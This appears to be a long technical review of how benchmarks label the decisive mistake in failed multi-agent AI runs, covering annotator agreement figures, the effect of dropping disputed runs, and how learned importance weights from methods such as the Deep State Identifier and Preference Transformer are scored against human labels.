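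The annotators worked from a looser guideline. They had to choose the one agent they thought directly responsible, and could be somewhat subjective as long as they could give reasons. If several agents had gone wrong, they chose the one with the most serious mistake. If none had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. They then marked a mistaken step by that agent. The most serious mistake need not be the earliest, so the guideline and the formula can lead to different steps.

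Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object that annotators can't apply the counterfactual test, because they have no perfect action to substitute at a given step and can't rerun the task from there. In their 88 failed runs, they marked every step that was wrong, went uncorrected and contributed to the failure. A step could count even if fixing it alone would not have saved the run. The average run had 1.56 such steps, and one had 12.

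Annotators for the Traverse benchmark (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*) mark the first mistake in an agent's run, as annotators already did with the first wrong step of a mathematical solution. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that is wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that leads the task away from any path to a solution. Annotators must not use hindsight. They keep the label even if the agent later repairs the mistake, so a run can contain a first mistake and still succeed. They can also answer that there is nothing to mark.

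*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step in TraceElephant as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. The rule takes each agent's job into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch it but doesn't, the label goes to the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then. Taken literally, "inevitable" means that every feasible continuation fails, and few steps would qualify because a language model could always notice the error one step later. In practice, annotators have to judge whether the agent responsible for catching the error has had a chance to do so.

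LongRCA has the opposite rule for missed checks and keeps the root-cause label on the step that introduced the error, even if a verifier fails to notice it. The root cause, which annotators mark, is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody had repaired by the end. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second follows it, the instruction is the root cause.

Annotators can also use hindsight here. In the travel run, the search results did not show whether the prices were per night. The benchmark's pricing rule gives the answer, but an annotator who judged the agent only on the evidence it had might not have counted step 73 as a mistake.

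Qi and colleagues built the TrajErrBench benchmark to accompany TrajDebug, their diagnostic method. Annotators mark the critical error, the earliest mistake responsible for the final failure, and ignore mistakes that the agent later corrected. The critical error has to contradict something the annotators can cite, such as the task instructions or an earlier observation.

For MP-Bench, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had experts judge every action in a run as correct or incorrect, rather than look for a single step. The experts marked every occurrence of a repeated failure. For each marked step, they wrote down what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead.

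### One failed run under each rule

These rules can give very different answers for the same run. In an invented example, a user asks a team of three agents on Wednesday to buy twelve office chairs for delivery by Friday.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the buyer to find ten chairs |
| 2 | Planner | Notices the slip and changes the number to twelve |
| 3 | Buyer | Picks a chair whose page gives a delivery time of five working days, and notes "arrives by Friday" |
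| 4 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the order with the request, and approves it |
| 5 | Buyer | Pays for the order, which cannot be cancelled |
| 6 | Planner | Tells the user that the chairs will arrive on Friday |

An annotator who applied the rules faithfully would mark these steps:

| Labels | Step marked |
|---|---|
| Traverse | 1 |
| TrajErrBench and LongRCA | 3 |
| TraceElephant | 4 |
| Who&When guideline | 3 or 5 |
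| MP-Bench | Any or all of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

Step 1 was wrong on the evidence available, since the request said twelve, and it is still the first mistake even though step 2 repaired it. Step 3 introduced the error that nobody fixed. The checker could have caught that error at step 4 but didn't, although on a literal reading failure became inevitable only with the payment at step 5. Under the Who&When guideline, an annotator who blames the buyer has to decide whether misreading a delivery time is more serious than spending money that the team can't get back. In MP-Bench, experts might disagree about whether the checker's approval of the order excuses step 5.

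The prompt for the models tested on Traverse used a slightly different definition, which added that an error must contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct solution. This would rule out step 1, so a model could lose the point for following its prompt.

The largest drop in the chance of success can come at either step 3 or step 4, depending on how often the checker catches bad orders. Suppose it catches nine in ten, and the team then always finds a suitable chair. The chance of success is still 0.9 after step 3 and falls to 0 when the checker misses the error at step 4, the step TraceElephant's rule picks. If the checker never catches anything, the chance is already 0 after step 3, which fits the choice LongRCA's rule would suggest. We can't tell from a log of this one run how often the checker catches bad orders.

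### How far annotators agreed

The benchmarks also differ in how many people read each run and what happened when they disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs labelled | Labelling | Agreement on the step | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | One of three experts at first, then group review | No chance-corrected figure | Discussion until all agreed |
| Traverse | About 1,400, plus successful runs | Two annotators per run | Kappa 0.73 | Third annotator; a few runs dropped |
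| TraceElephant | 220 | Three annotators shared the runs | Alpha 0.64 | Discussion until all agreed |
| TrajErrBench, tool use | 400 | Three annotators per run | Kappa 0.91 | Majority vote |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 86 | Three annotators per run | Kappa 0.67 | Majority vote; 24 runs dropped |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | One student for most runs, two or three for 294 | 40.3% of pairs | Two experts; 60 runs dropped |
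| MP-Bench | 289 | Three experts per run | All three marked 16.2% of flagged steps | All marks kept |

The figures in the agreement column are not directly comparable. For Traverse, annotators also agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake, with a kappa of 0.77. Its runs average 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal work and 10 for biological data analysis. Rahman and colleagues do not say whether the 0.73 agreement figure includes runs that both annotators left unmarked. Well over a thousand of their 2,518 runs have no first mistake, so agreement that there was nothing to mark could account for a good part of that figure.

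TraceElephant's three annotators had at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems, and agreed better on the responsible agent (alpha 0.72) than on the step. But Chen and colleagues divided the runs among the annotators. Alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labelled, and they do not report how many there were. Discussion then made all the final labels unanimous, so the unanimity reflects the procedure, not how clear the runs were.

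The Who&When experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 runs and were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Some of that uncertainty came from gaps in the logs. Chen and colleagues re-examined the logs and concluded that in at least 21% of the runs a developer could not reliably assign blame, because the log recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Annotators who discuss such a run can agree on a label, but they still won't know what the agent received.

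LongRCA gives the fullest account of disagreement. Its 22 annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically took 30 to 40 minutes to label a run. More than one student labelled 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The two students chose the same step in 125 pairs. Of the other 185 pairs, only 31 had labels within five steps of each other, and 118 had labels more than 20 steps apart.

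Disagreement about which agent to blame helps explain the gaps. When two students blamed the same agent, they chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different agents, they chose the same step 3.8% of the time, and the median distance between their labels was 42 steps. Students whose labels were that far apart often had different explanations of the failure, rather than just being unsure where a shared explanation began.

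Accepting near misses therefore raises agreement in LongRCA only from 40.3% to 50.3%. A fixed margin is also more lenient in shorter runs, and half the Who&When runs have ten steps or fewer. A margin of five steps either side accepts at least six of the steps in a ten-step run, but at most 11 in a run of 145 steps, the median for LongRCA.

### Why tool-use runs reached 0.91

Agreement on the tool-use half of TrajErrBench is far higher than anything else in the table. Its runs average 29 steps and come from simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where written policies settle many questions. In one run, the agent clearly erred by offering to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, because the policy said that all flights in a reservation must share a cabin. The annotators also saw which requirements the final database failed to meet, so they could work backwards from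 a known fault.

Every annotator also saw the answers of three language models before labelling, and those models had received the full details of the failure too. This makes the agreement figure harder to trust, because if three people start from the same suggestions, their agreement partly reflects the suggestions. Qi and colleagues found that in the tool-use runs, the final label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer 77% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's 65% and GPT-5.4's 53%. They take the spread as a sign that no single model determined the labels, which is fair, but a model's answers could match the labels because they influenced the annotators or because they were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro later got the highest score of the seven directly prompted models on the same runs, which fits both explanations. To find out, some annotators would have to label the runs without suggestions.

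Traverse's annotators also saw suggestions from models, with instructions to check each step for themselves.

The pilot study gives some idea of how well people agree on a harder version of the task. Kappa was 0.538 when its annotators judged whether each step was an error. It fell to 0.378 when they judged whether each non-critical error was repaired, still in use at the end, or never used again. TrajErrBench and LongRCA both rely on this second kind of judgement, because annotators must decide which mistakes the agent repaired before they can pass over them.

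### What happens when disputed runs disappear

Qi and colleagues had three people label 110 coding runs. They removed the 24 runs in which no two annotators chose the same step, then computed a kappa of 0.67 on the other 86. Each remaining run had at least one matching pair of annotators out of three, so agreement between pairs could not have been below 33%.

Keeping only the runs where at least two of three annotators agree can nearly double the measured agreement, even if all three are guessing. Suppose each run has five plausible steps and each annotator picks one at random. Any two annotators match 20% of the time, and at least two of the three match in 52% of runs. If the researchers keep only those runs, agreement between pairs rises to 0.20/0.52, or 38%.

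The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for all 110 coding runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the 86 runs that remained. A run counts as 100% in that average if all three annotators agree and 33% if only two do, so all three agreed on about half of the 86. Including the 24 dropped runs at 0% lowers the average to 52%. Kappa for all 110 runs would also be about 0.5, because annotators would rarely pick the same step by chance in runs of about 120 steps.

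It is reasonable to leave disputed runs out of a benchmark, because nobody can mark a method right or wrong without an answer to compare it with. But the agreement figure should come from all the runs that people read, not only those kept in the benchmark. LongRCA's 40.3% is closer to this, because Yunfei Zhang and colleagues computed it before anyone resolved the disputes, although they had already excluded invalid or poorly supported submissions. A method's score on the released runs is also weak evidence of how well it would do on the disputed ones, which may be where a developer most needs help.

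### One right answer or several

Every benchmark in the table except MP-Bench ends up with at most one marked step per run, chosen by vote, discussion or a further annotator. In and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because many failures have several valid explanations. In their example, one analyst expects a team of agents to search the web before writing any code and blames the agent that went straight to the code. Another thinks starting with code is fine and blames a later step. Their figures are consistent with this argument, since all three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, while two marked 27.8% and just one marked 56.1%.

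The competing rules are good evidence for their view. LongRCA and TraceElephant would blame different agents for the late chairs. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether a missed check outweighs the error it missed, so a closer reading of the log would not resolve the difference. A guideline can reasonably settle such a question by stipulating an answer, as long as anyone who uses the labels knows that it did.

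Requiring annotators to choose a single decisive mistake can also hide the fact that some runs have none. Rahman and colleagues found 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed, in which the failure built up gradually with no single decisive mistake. Under the Who&When guideline, annotators would still have assigned each of these runs a responsible agent and a mistaken step, and a reader could not have distinguished them from the other runs by their labels.

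The experts in MP-Bench may have disagreed because they overlooked mistakes, rather than because they saw the failures differently. They had to mark every incorrect action, and anyone doing that for a 33-step log will miss some. Suppose that, of every 100 steps flagged by at least one expert, 12 are blatant mistakes that everyone catches and 88 are subtle mistakes of a kind that each expert has a one-in-three chance of spotting. All three experts would then mark about 17 of the 100 steps, exactly two would mark about 28, and only one would mark about 56. This nearly matches the published split without assuming any difference of perspective.

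One chance in three would be a poor rate for paid specialists who passed an interview and a test, so overlooked steps probably don't explain all of the disagreement. A second pass could measure how much they explain, by having each expert review the steps that only the others had marked and say whether she now agreed. In and colleagues combined the first-pass marks directly, but the written reasons they collected would be a good starting point for such a check.

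LongRCA offers some evidence that part of the disagreement comes from annotators overlooking things in the logs. Before the main round, its annotators practised on 100 runs, and their pairs of labels matched 24.7% of the time. The researchers then improved how annotators searched the logs and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause. In the main round, the same group matched 40.3% of the time. The two sets contained different runs, so the comparison is loose. But if the improved procedure did reduce disagreement, the disagreement it removed came from oversights rather than from different valid readings of a run.

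Keeping all the marks also has a drawback, because it preserves mistakes. In MP-Bench, a step enters the answer key if one expert marks it, even if that expert misread the log. Discussion would have given the other experts a chance to point out the error, but it might equally have let the most confident person win, and readers couldn't tell from the final label which had happened.

### Scoring against a ranking

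MP-Bench turns its marks into a ranking. The steps that all three experts marked come first, then those with two marks, then those with one. A model reads each log three times, and the researchers rank its answers in the same way, by how many of the three readings flagged each step. They then compare the two rankings with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for putting important items near the top. With $g_i$ for the value of the item in position $i$, a standard form is

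$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}.$$

Suppose three experts read the log of the chair order. All three mark step 3, two mark step 4, and steps 1 and 5 get one mark each. If each step's value is its number of marks, the best order scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 1/2.32 = 5.19. A model that ranks step 1 first, followed by 3, 4 and 5, scores 1/1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 + 1/2.32 = 4.32, so its nDCG is 0.83. A benchmark that accepts only step 3 would give the model's top choice 0. A developer working down the model's list would find the delivery problem at the second step she checked, so 0.83 is arguably the more useful score, though it is high for a model whose first choice was a slip that had no effect.

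Like raw agreement, nDCG has to be compared with chance. On runs by automatically assembled teams, which average eight steps, random guessing scores 0.31 and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 0.79. On the longer runs of a hand-designed team, the scores are 0.13 and 0.44. These scores use a version of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps with more marks and counts only the top five. Correcting them for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.69 for the short runs and 0.36 for the long ones, so length makes this task harder too.

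The number of experts who mark a step is a questionable measure of its importance, because it also reflects how easy the mistake is to see. Everyone notices a command that fails with an error message. A false assumption twenty steps earlier may have caused the run to fail, but if only one expert catches it, it ranks at the bottom. The pilot study had a stricter version of this problem, because it counted an error only if all three annotators saw it.

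In and colleagues conclude from the high scores that earlier reports of near-random performance came from flawed benchmarks and not from weak models. Their experiment can't show this, because it used newer models and also changed the labelling rule, the scoring and the number of attempts. Results on the old benchmark suggest that weak models did contribute. In 2025 the best method that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tried on Who&When found the labelled step in 14.2% of runs. A year later Yunfei Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods on the same runs with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the methods found the step in 30% to 36% of them. The settings differed somewhat, but both studies used labels that gave one answer per run.

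### Which conclusions survive a change of annotator

Researchers can also keep the individual labels and test how much the scores depend on whose label is used. Yunfei Zhang and colleagues did this with the 294 runs that had several annotations. They drew one student's label at random for each run, scored six methods that used the same language model against those labels, and repeated this 10,000 times.

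With exact matching, their own method ranked first in every draw, and the full ranking of the six methods was the same in 98.4% of draws. When a guess within five steps counted as correct, their method still ranked first in 99.7% of draws, but the full ranking was the same in only 72.2%. The choice of annotator therefore hardly affects which method ranks first, though it can change the order of the others.

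In the same data, two students reading the same log agreed only 40.3% of the time, so a method's score is better compared with that figure than with 100%. The winning method found the exact step in 23.5% of runs on average when scored against randomly drawn labels, which means it matched a student more than half as often as another student did.

This test covers only the errors on which annotators differ. All the students used activity summaries from a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to navigate the logs, and the six methods also ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The summaries were supposed to be purely factual, and each label needed support from the original log. But if a summary left out an important event and the students overlooked it as a result, it would be missing from their labels in all 10,000 draws.

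## Scoring learned importance weights against human labels

Learned importance weights are numbers, so to compare them with an annotator's yes-or-no marks, researchers usually select every step whose weight exceeds a threshold, or the $k$ steps with the highest weights. They then count how many of those steps the annotator also marked.

### From weights to a score

Suppose a model gives a ten-step run the following weights, and annotators A and B each mark the two steps they consider decisive.

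| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | .02 | .05 | .20 | .03 | .10 | .05 | .25 | .05 | .20 | .05 |
| A | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | | |
| B | | | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |

The model's top three steps are 3, 7 and 9. Precision is the share of selected steps that the annotator marked, here 2/3 against A. Recall is the share of the annotator's marks that the selection includes, here 2/2. The F1 score combines them:

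$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{selected} + \text{marked}} = \frac{2 \times 2}{3 + 2} = 0.8.$$

The score against B is also 0.8. No selection of three steps could do better against two marks, because at least one of the three must miss. The number of steps selected therefore has a large effect on the score:

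| Steps selected | F1 against A | F1 against B | Random selection of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 7 and 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 7, 3 and 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 7, 3, 9 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Steps 3 and 9 have equal weights, so selecting two steps gives a score against A of either perfect or 0.5, depending on how the software breaks the tie. A threshold has similar problems. Selecting steps above the average weight of 0.10 gives the top three, but including steps equal to the average adds step 5.

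Average precision needs no cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each marked step in the full ranking. Against A, step 7 ranks first, with a precision of 1, and step 3 ranks second or third, with a precision of 1 or 2/3. The average precision is therefore 1 or 0.83, compared with 0.37 for a random ranking.

If a third annotator had marked only step 8, the model's top choice of step 7 would fail an exact match but pass with a margin of one step. With that margin, 30% of random guesses would also pass.

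### The chance level and the human level

An F1 of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a blind guess would score. In a ten-step run with two marked steps, selecting three steps at random scores 0.24 on average, while selecting all ten steps scores 0.33. If annotators mark a fraction $p$ of the steps, selecting every step scores $2p/(1+p)$, and no blind guess does better on average. This baseline is close to zero when marks are rare and reaches 0.67 when annotators mark half the steps.

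Comparing the annotators with each other is also useful. A and B each marked two steps and share one, so they score 0.5 against each other. The model scores higher against each of them, but it selected three steps, enough to cover both annotators' choices. Its higher scores therefore don't show that it understands the run better than they do. If the model also selects only two, it averages 0.75 over A and B, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.5.

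Combining the labels hides this disagreement. The model's three steps score 1.0 against the steps that either annotator marked, but 0.5 against the one step that both marked. Annotators in the failure-attribution benchmarks often chose different steps, so a study should report how it combined its annotators' labels along with the score.

Researchers also replace human labels with other references, and the choice of reference can matter as much as the method. *Self-Credit* (2026) trains search agents to cite the turns that mattered in their own runs. On a benchmark of research questions, the cited turns had an F1 of 36.0% against turns that opened a document with the needed evidence, 59.7% against turns whose search found such a document, and 71.7% against turns that a stronger language model judged important. The paper also compares its reward adjustments with random selection.

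### Deep State Identifier

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) compared learned weights directly with human labels. Its method, the Deep State Identifier, uses two neural networks. A return predictor takes a video of a run and predicts its return, or whether the run succeeded. A detector then gives each frame a mask value $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the frame by $m_t$ and passes the result back to the predictor. A high value means the detector rates the state as critical.

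Three losses train the detector, with fixed coefficients that set their relative strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_{\text{compactness}} + \lambda_v \mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}.$$

The importance preservation loss penalises the detector if the predictor gets the return wrong from the masked video. The detector could satisfy this loss by keeping every frame, so the compactness loss penalises the sum of the mask values. This may lead the detector to drop frames that matter, so the reverse loss inverts the mask and penalises the detector if the predictor can still get the return right from the dropped frames. In the code for success-or-failure tasks, the reverse loss pushes that prediction towards 50%, so that the dropped frames don't indicate either outcome.

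Liu and colleagues tested their detector in a grid world with six rooms and a corridor. The agent sees only a small area around itself and has to open unlocked doors, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the ball behind it. They scored the detector against states that they "intuitively labeled as critical". According to the supplement, they identified these by visual inspection as the states just before or after the agent opens a door or picks up a key. They don't report how many people labelled the states or how well the labellers agreed. The labels are best read as a rule from people who knew the task, since independent annotators might have chosen different states.

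| Losses used | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Importance only | 68.98 |
| Importance and compactness | Unstable |
| Compactness and reverse | 74.42 |
| Importance and reverse | 76.09 |
| All three | 80.28 |

Liu and colleagues note that with only the importance loss, the detector marks every state as critical. Its F1 score of 68.98 is therefore what any method would get by selecting everything. If they computed F1 in the usual way over all states, this score equals $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of states labeled critical, which implies that $p$ is about 53%. The full method scores 80.28, an improvement of 11.3 points, or 36% of the distance from 68.98 to a perfect score. This improvement is real but much smaller than 80.28 suggests on its own.

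The detector's average confidence shows where the remaining errors may come from. It is 88% around opening the locked door, 78% around picking up the key, and 50% to 57% for ordinary states, so a threshold of 50% would also select many ordinary states. Around unlocked doors, confidence is 81% if the agent has the key and 67% if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues consider this difference a strength, because an agent without the key cannot finish. But their labelling rule counts both kinds of door opening as critical, so a detector that learned the distinction perfectly could score lower for it.

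The training data also gave the predictor an easier way to tell success from failure. Some runs came from an optimal search algorithm and others from a randomly exploring agent. If most failures came from the random agent, the predictor could identify them by aimless movement in almost any frame, without recognising keys or doors. The researchers also searched for the three coefficients on the same grid world, where the settings they list gave F1 scores between 76.4 and 83.8, so they may have tuned the method partly with the labels they later used to score it.

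### Perturbing the agent instead

Liu and colleagues had no labels for the Atari game Pong, so they used a different test. They took the 30 states with the highest mask values, perturbed the agent's action whenever it reached one, and measured how far its win rate fell. A bad action in a state that matters should make the agent lose more often.

| How the method chose 30 states | Fall in win rate |
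|---|---|
| RUDDER | 19.9 |
| Attention in a recurrent network | 25.3 |
| Rationale Net | 29.2 |
| Saliency | 30.3 |
| At random | 54.9 |
| EDGE | 65.5 |
| Deep State Identifier, trained on one agent | 77.7 |
| Deep State Identifier, trained on several agents | 85.9 |

Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18.6% over EDGE, an earlier method that also needs the agent's actions and policy. They give the random baseline in a separate table, and comparing it with the other results shows that four of the five earlier methods did less damage than random choice. Those figures come from the EDGE study, whose set-up may have differed, but they show that a ranking of methods can be misleading without a chance level.

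The detector trained on one agent also did worse than random when the researchers attacked agents it hadn't seen, with falls of 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 for random. Training it on several agents raised the falls to between 77 and 85 points. This fits the idea that a state's importance depends on the policy.

Another experiment used the detected states to decide how many steps ahead a learning algorithm should look in the game Seaquest. The average return rose from 1,987 to 4,147, but choosing the number of steps at random raised it to 3,250.

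The Pong test measures how actions affect the outcome, which is often what developers care about. It can't show whether a person would have marked the same states, so the evidence for agreement with human labels comes only from the grid world.

### Preference Transformer

The Deep State Identifier learns from returns, whereas Preference Transformer (Kim et al., 2023) learns its weights from human comparisons of 100-step clips. One part of the network gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ based on the clip up to that point. Another part uses the whole clip to give the step a weight $w_t$. The weights in a clip sum to 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two clips' weighted sums $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ instead of their unweighted sums.

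The evidence that the weights find critical events is a set of example curves and videos. In one clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal. In another, it spikes when the robot flips over. Both events look important, but Kim and colleagues chose the examples after seeing the weights, and nobody had marked the critical events beforehand. An independent test would need people to mark critical events in randomly chosen clips, including clips where the weights spike for no visible reason.

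Agents trained with the method perform much better in the mazes, averaging 49.4 on the benchmark's scale compared with 20.2 for a standard reward model. But we can learn little about the weights from this. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher that prefers whichever clip has the larger unweighted sum of true rewards, and the averages were 50.0 and 26.3. Equal weights are correct for that teacher, so the advantage can't have come from discovering which steps the teacher weighted more. Kim and colleagues suggest that it came from the network's use of history.

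Preferences can't determine the weights in any case, because they constrain only the weighted sum. For a two-step clip, consider these solutions:

| Solution | Weights | Rewards | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25, 0.75 | 4, 0 | 1 |

Both solutions predict the same preference against any other clip, but the first weights the steps equally, while the second gives the later step three times the weight of the earlier one. A real network has to fit many clips with shared parameters, which rules out some combinations, but the training loss does not distinguish between the rest.

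Multiplying each weight by its reward does not solve the problem, even though both solutions then give contributions of 1 and 0. Because the weights sum to 1, adding 10 to every reward raises every clip's weighted sum by 10 and leaves all predictions unchanged. But in the second solution, the contributions become 3.5 and 7.5, so the later step now contributes more.

Kim and colleagues train the agent on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, and this can reverse a preference. Suppose another clip has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and rewards of 1.5 and 1.5. Its weighted sum is 1.5, so the model predicts that people will prefer it to the clip in the table. But its plain sum is 3, while the clip in the table has a plain sum of 4 under the second solution. An agent maximising the plain sum would therefore favour the clip in the table, which people are predicted to reject. Kim and colleagues leave training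 the agent with the weights to future work.

### Weights from a world model or a demonstration

Other methods avoid this ambiguity by taking the weights from a source other than the preferences. Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes them from a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the network's attention to step $t$, averaged over its layers. An extra loss pulls the reward for each step towards $\alpha_t \hat G$, where $\hat G$ is the reward model's total for the clip.

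Verma and Metcalf reason that steps that help predict what follows also summarise the clip, and that people attend to these steps when judging it. They support this mainly with the performance of trained agents. On robot-arm tasks, their method reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56% for the method it extends. Spreading each clip's total evenly over its steps did about as well as the older method, so the attention weights contributed to the improvement. But a script generated the preferences by adding up true rewards, so the experiments don't test whether the weights match human attention.

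They illustrate the weights themselves with an attention map from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the network attends to the point where the character jumps off a platform towards a rope. They acknowledge that states important to the world model may not be important to a given person, and leave that comparison to future work.

Scoring these weights against marked mistakes is also difficult because attention has no sign, so an annotator can't tell from the weight alone whether a step helped or hurt. If a clip has a total reward of 10 and a blunder receives 40% of the attention, the blunder's target reward is +4, though the preference loss can push its reward away from that target.

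Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step, their method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. Closer steps get higher weights:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-d_k/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. They then enter the preference formula as in Preference Transformer, but since they are fixed in advance, training can't trade them off against the rewards.

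With 100 scripted preferences and one demonstration, the method closed a box in 46.8% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for a standard reward model. With 200 preferences from experienced human annotators, it reached 56.4%, compared with 19.2% for Preference Transformer. Making the weights equal lowered success rates. Gao and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards step by step for clips from two tasks, and these rewards closely followed the true reward.

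They also compared the overall distribution of learned rewards with that of the true rewards. Their method came much closer, with a divergence of 0.48 compared with 4.46 for the standard model. But this comparison ignores when rewards occur, so shuffling the true rewards among the steps would give a divergence of zero and still assign credit to the wrong steps.

One of their experiments shows why an agent's performance is a poor test of its weights. They used the same demonstration-based weights in two ways. With 200 preferences, the success rate on a sweeping task was 74.8% when the weights entered the preference formula and 36.8% when they entered the loss from Hindsight PRIOR, even though the weights were equally accurate in both cases.

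None of these checks uses human marks, and the method would probably do badly against marks on mistakes. Suppose a clip follows the demonstration closely for two steps, at a distance of 0.1 each, and then makes a fatal error at a distance of 2. With $\tau = 0.7$, the setting that worked best, the weights are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03. The step an annotator would most likely mark gets almost no weight. The weights therefore don't identify what went wrong, though they may help the agent learn what success looks like.

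### What moved the judge and what moved the outcome

A label can mark the moment that affected the viewer's preference or the moment that affected the outcome. If a viewer rejects a clip because the agent falls off the bridge without the key, a model of her preferences should give the fall a high weight, while a model of the outcome should give it none.

Preference Transformer tries to identify the states that influence the judge, and the Deep State Identifier tries to identify those that influence the outcome. An earlier version of Hindsight PRIOR, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), attempted something closer to both. It derived one set of weights from predicting the next state and another from a classifier that took both clips as input and predicted which one the teacher preferred. In the second set, a state's weight depended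 on how strongly it affected the classifier's prediction. Verma and Metcalf added the classifier because a clip may win only when its rival fails, in which case nothing in the winning clip deserves extra credit. They tested the method with a scripted teacher in a small grid world, so they couldn't show whether either set of weights matched what people notice.

People can misjudge which states affected the outcome, and replay can sometimes check their labels. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replays the decisions of simulated firefighting agents with different actions. Four critics, the networks that estimate returns during training, explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return. But their errors in assigning credit to individual actions were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action zero credit. Zero credit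 is the baseline here, as random selection is for F1. The replays were also noisy. At most moments the measured credit was about as large as its sampling error, but noise of that size can't account for errors so much larger than the credit itself.

The best available way to find out why a judge preferred a clip is to ask her. Replaying the task does not help explain her preference.

### Asking people what drove their choice

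In *Tell me why* (2024), people choose between two trajectories and then mark the time steps that were essential to their decision. The method measures how strongly each step affects the reward model's output and trains the model to bring those values closer to the marks. It softens the marks slightly to allow for errors in them. Marks like these are the right kind of label for scoring Preference Transformer's weights, but if a model has trained on such marks, its agreement with people has to be tested on marks not used in training.

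Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, ask for an explanation in words instead. GPT-4 identifies the features in the explanation, such as speed or distance from people, and whether the person liked a high or a low value. A search then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. Training raises the reward there if the comment was favourable and lowers it if not. The same researchers combined preferences with highlights in *POLITE* (2024).

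The PREDILECT study used a simulated robot that had to reach a star without disturbing three people. Two groups of 20 participants each made 400 comparisons in total. One group could also explain its choices, and did so in 61% of the cases where it had a preference. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 without them. GPT-4 identified the features in the explanations correctly 86% of the time, judged against a human reader.

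That figure covers how the comments were read but not how the moments were chosen, and the method seems weakest at choosing moments. For the comment "Did not hit a human", GPT-4 returned a high distance from people as the feature the participant liked. The search would then highlight the stretch where the robot was farthest from everyone, though the participant may well have been thinking of when the robot came close and steered away. The search also looks only in the preferred clip, although people may choose a clip because of what happened in the other one. PREDILECT's highlights are therefore inferences about what people noticed and shouldn't serve as human labels in a test.

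In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose reason labels along with their preference, and the model learns to predict those labels from a summary of the whole clip. The labels record why someone preferred a clip but not when in the clip the reason arose.

Marks on time steps avoid these problems, but they still depend on people knowing what influenced their choices. Someone who rejected a clip for the robot's jerky movement throughout may mark the collision at the end because it is easier to point to. To check for this, researchers could cut or replace the marked steps and ask other viewers to compare the clips again. If the preferences hardly change, the marks probably missed the main reason for the original choice.

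### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

An F1 score against human labels, even accurate ones, measures only plausibility, which is how well the weights agree with what people consider important. Research on explaining neural networks distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is how well the weights agree with what the model uses. One can test faithfulness by removing the highly weighted steps and checking whether the model's prediction changes more than it does after removing the same number of steps at random.

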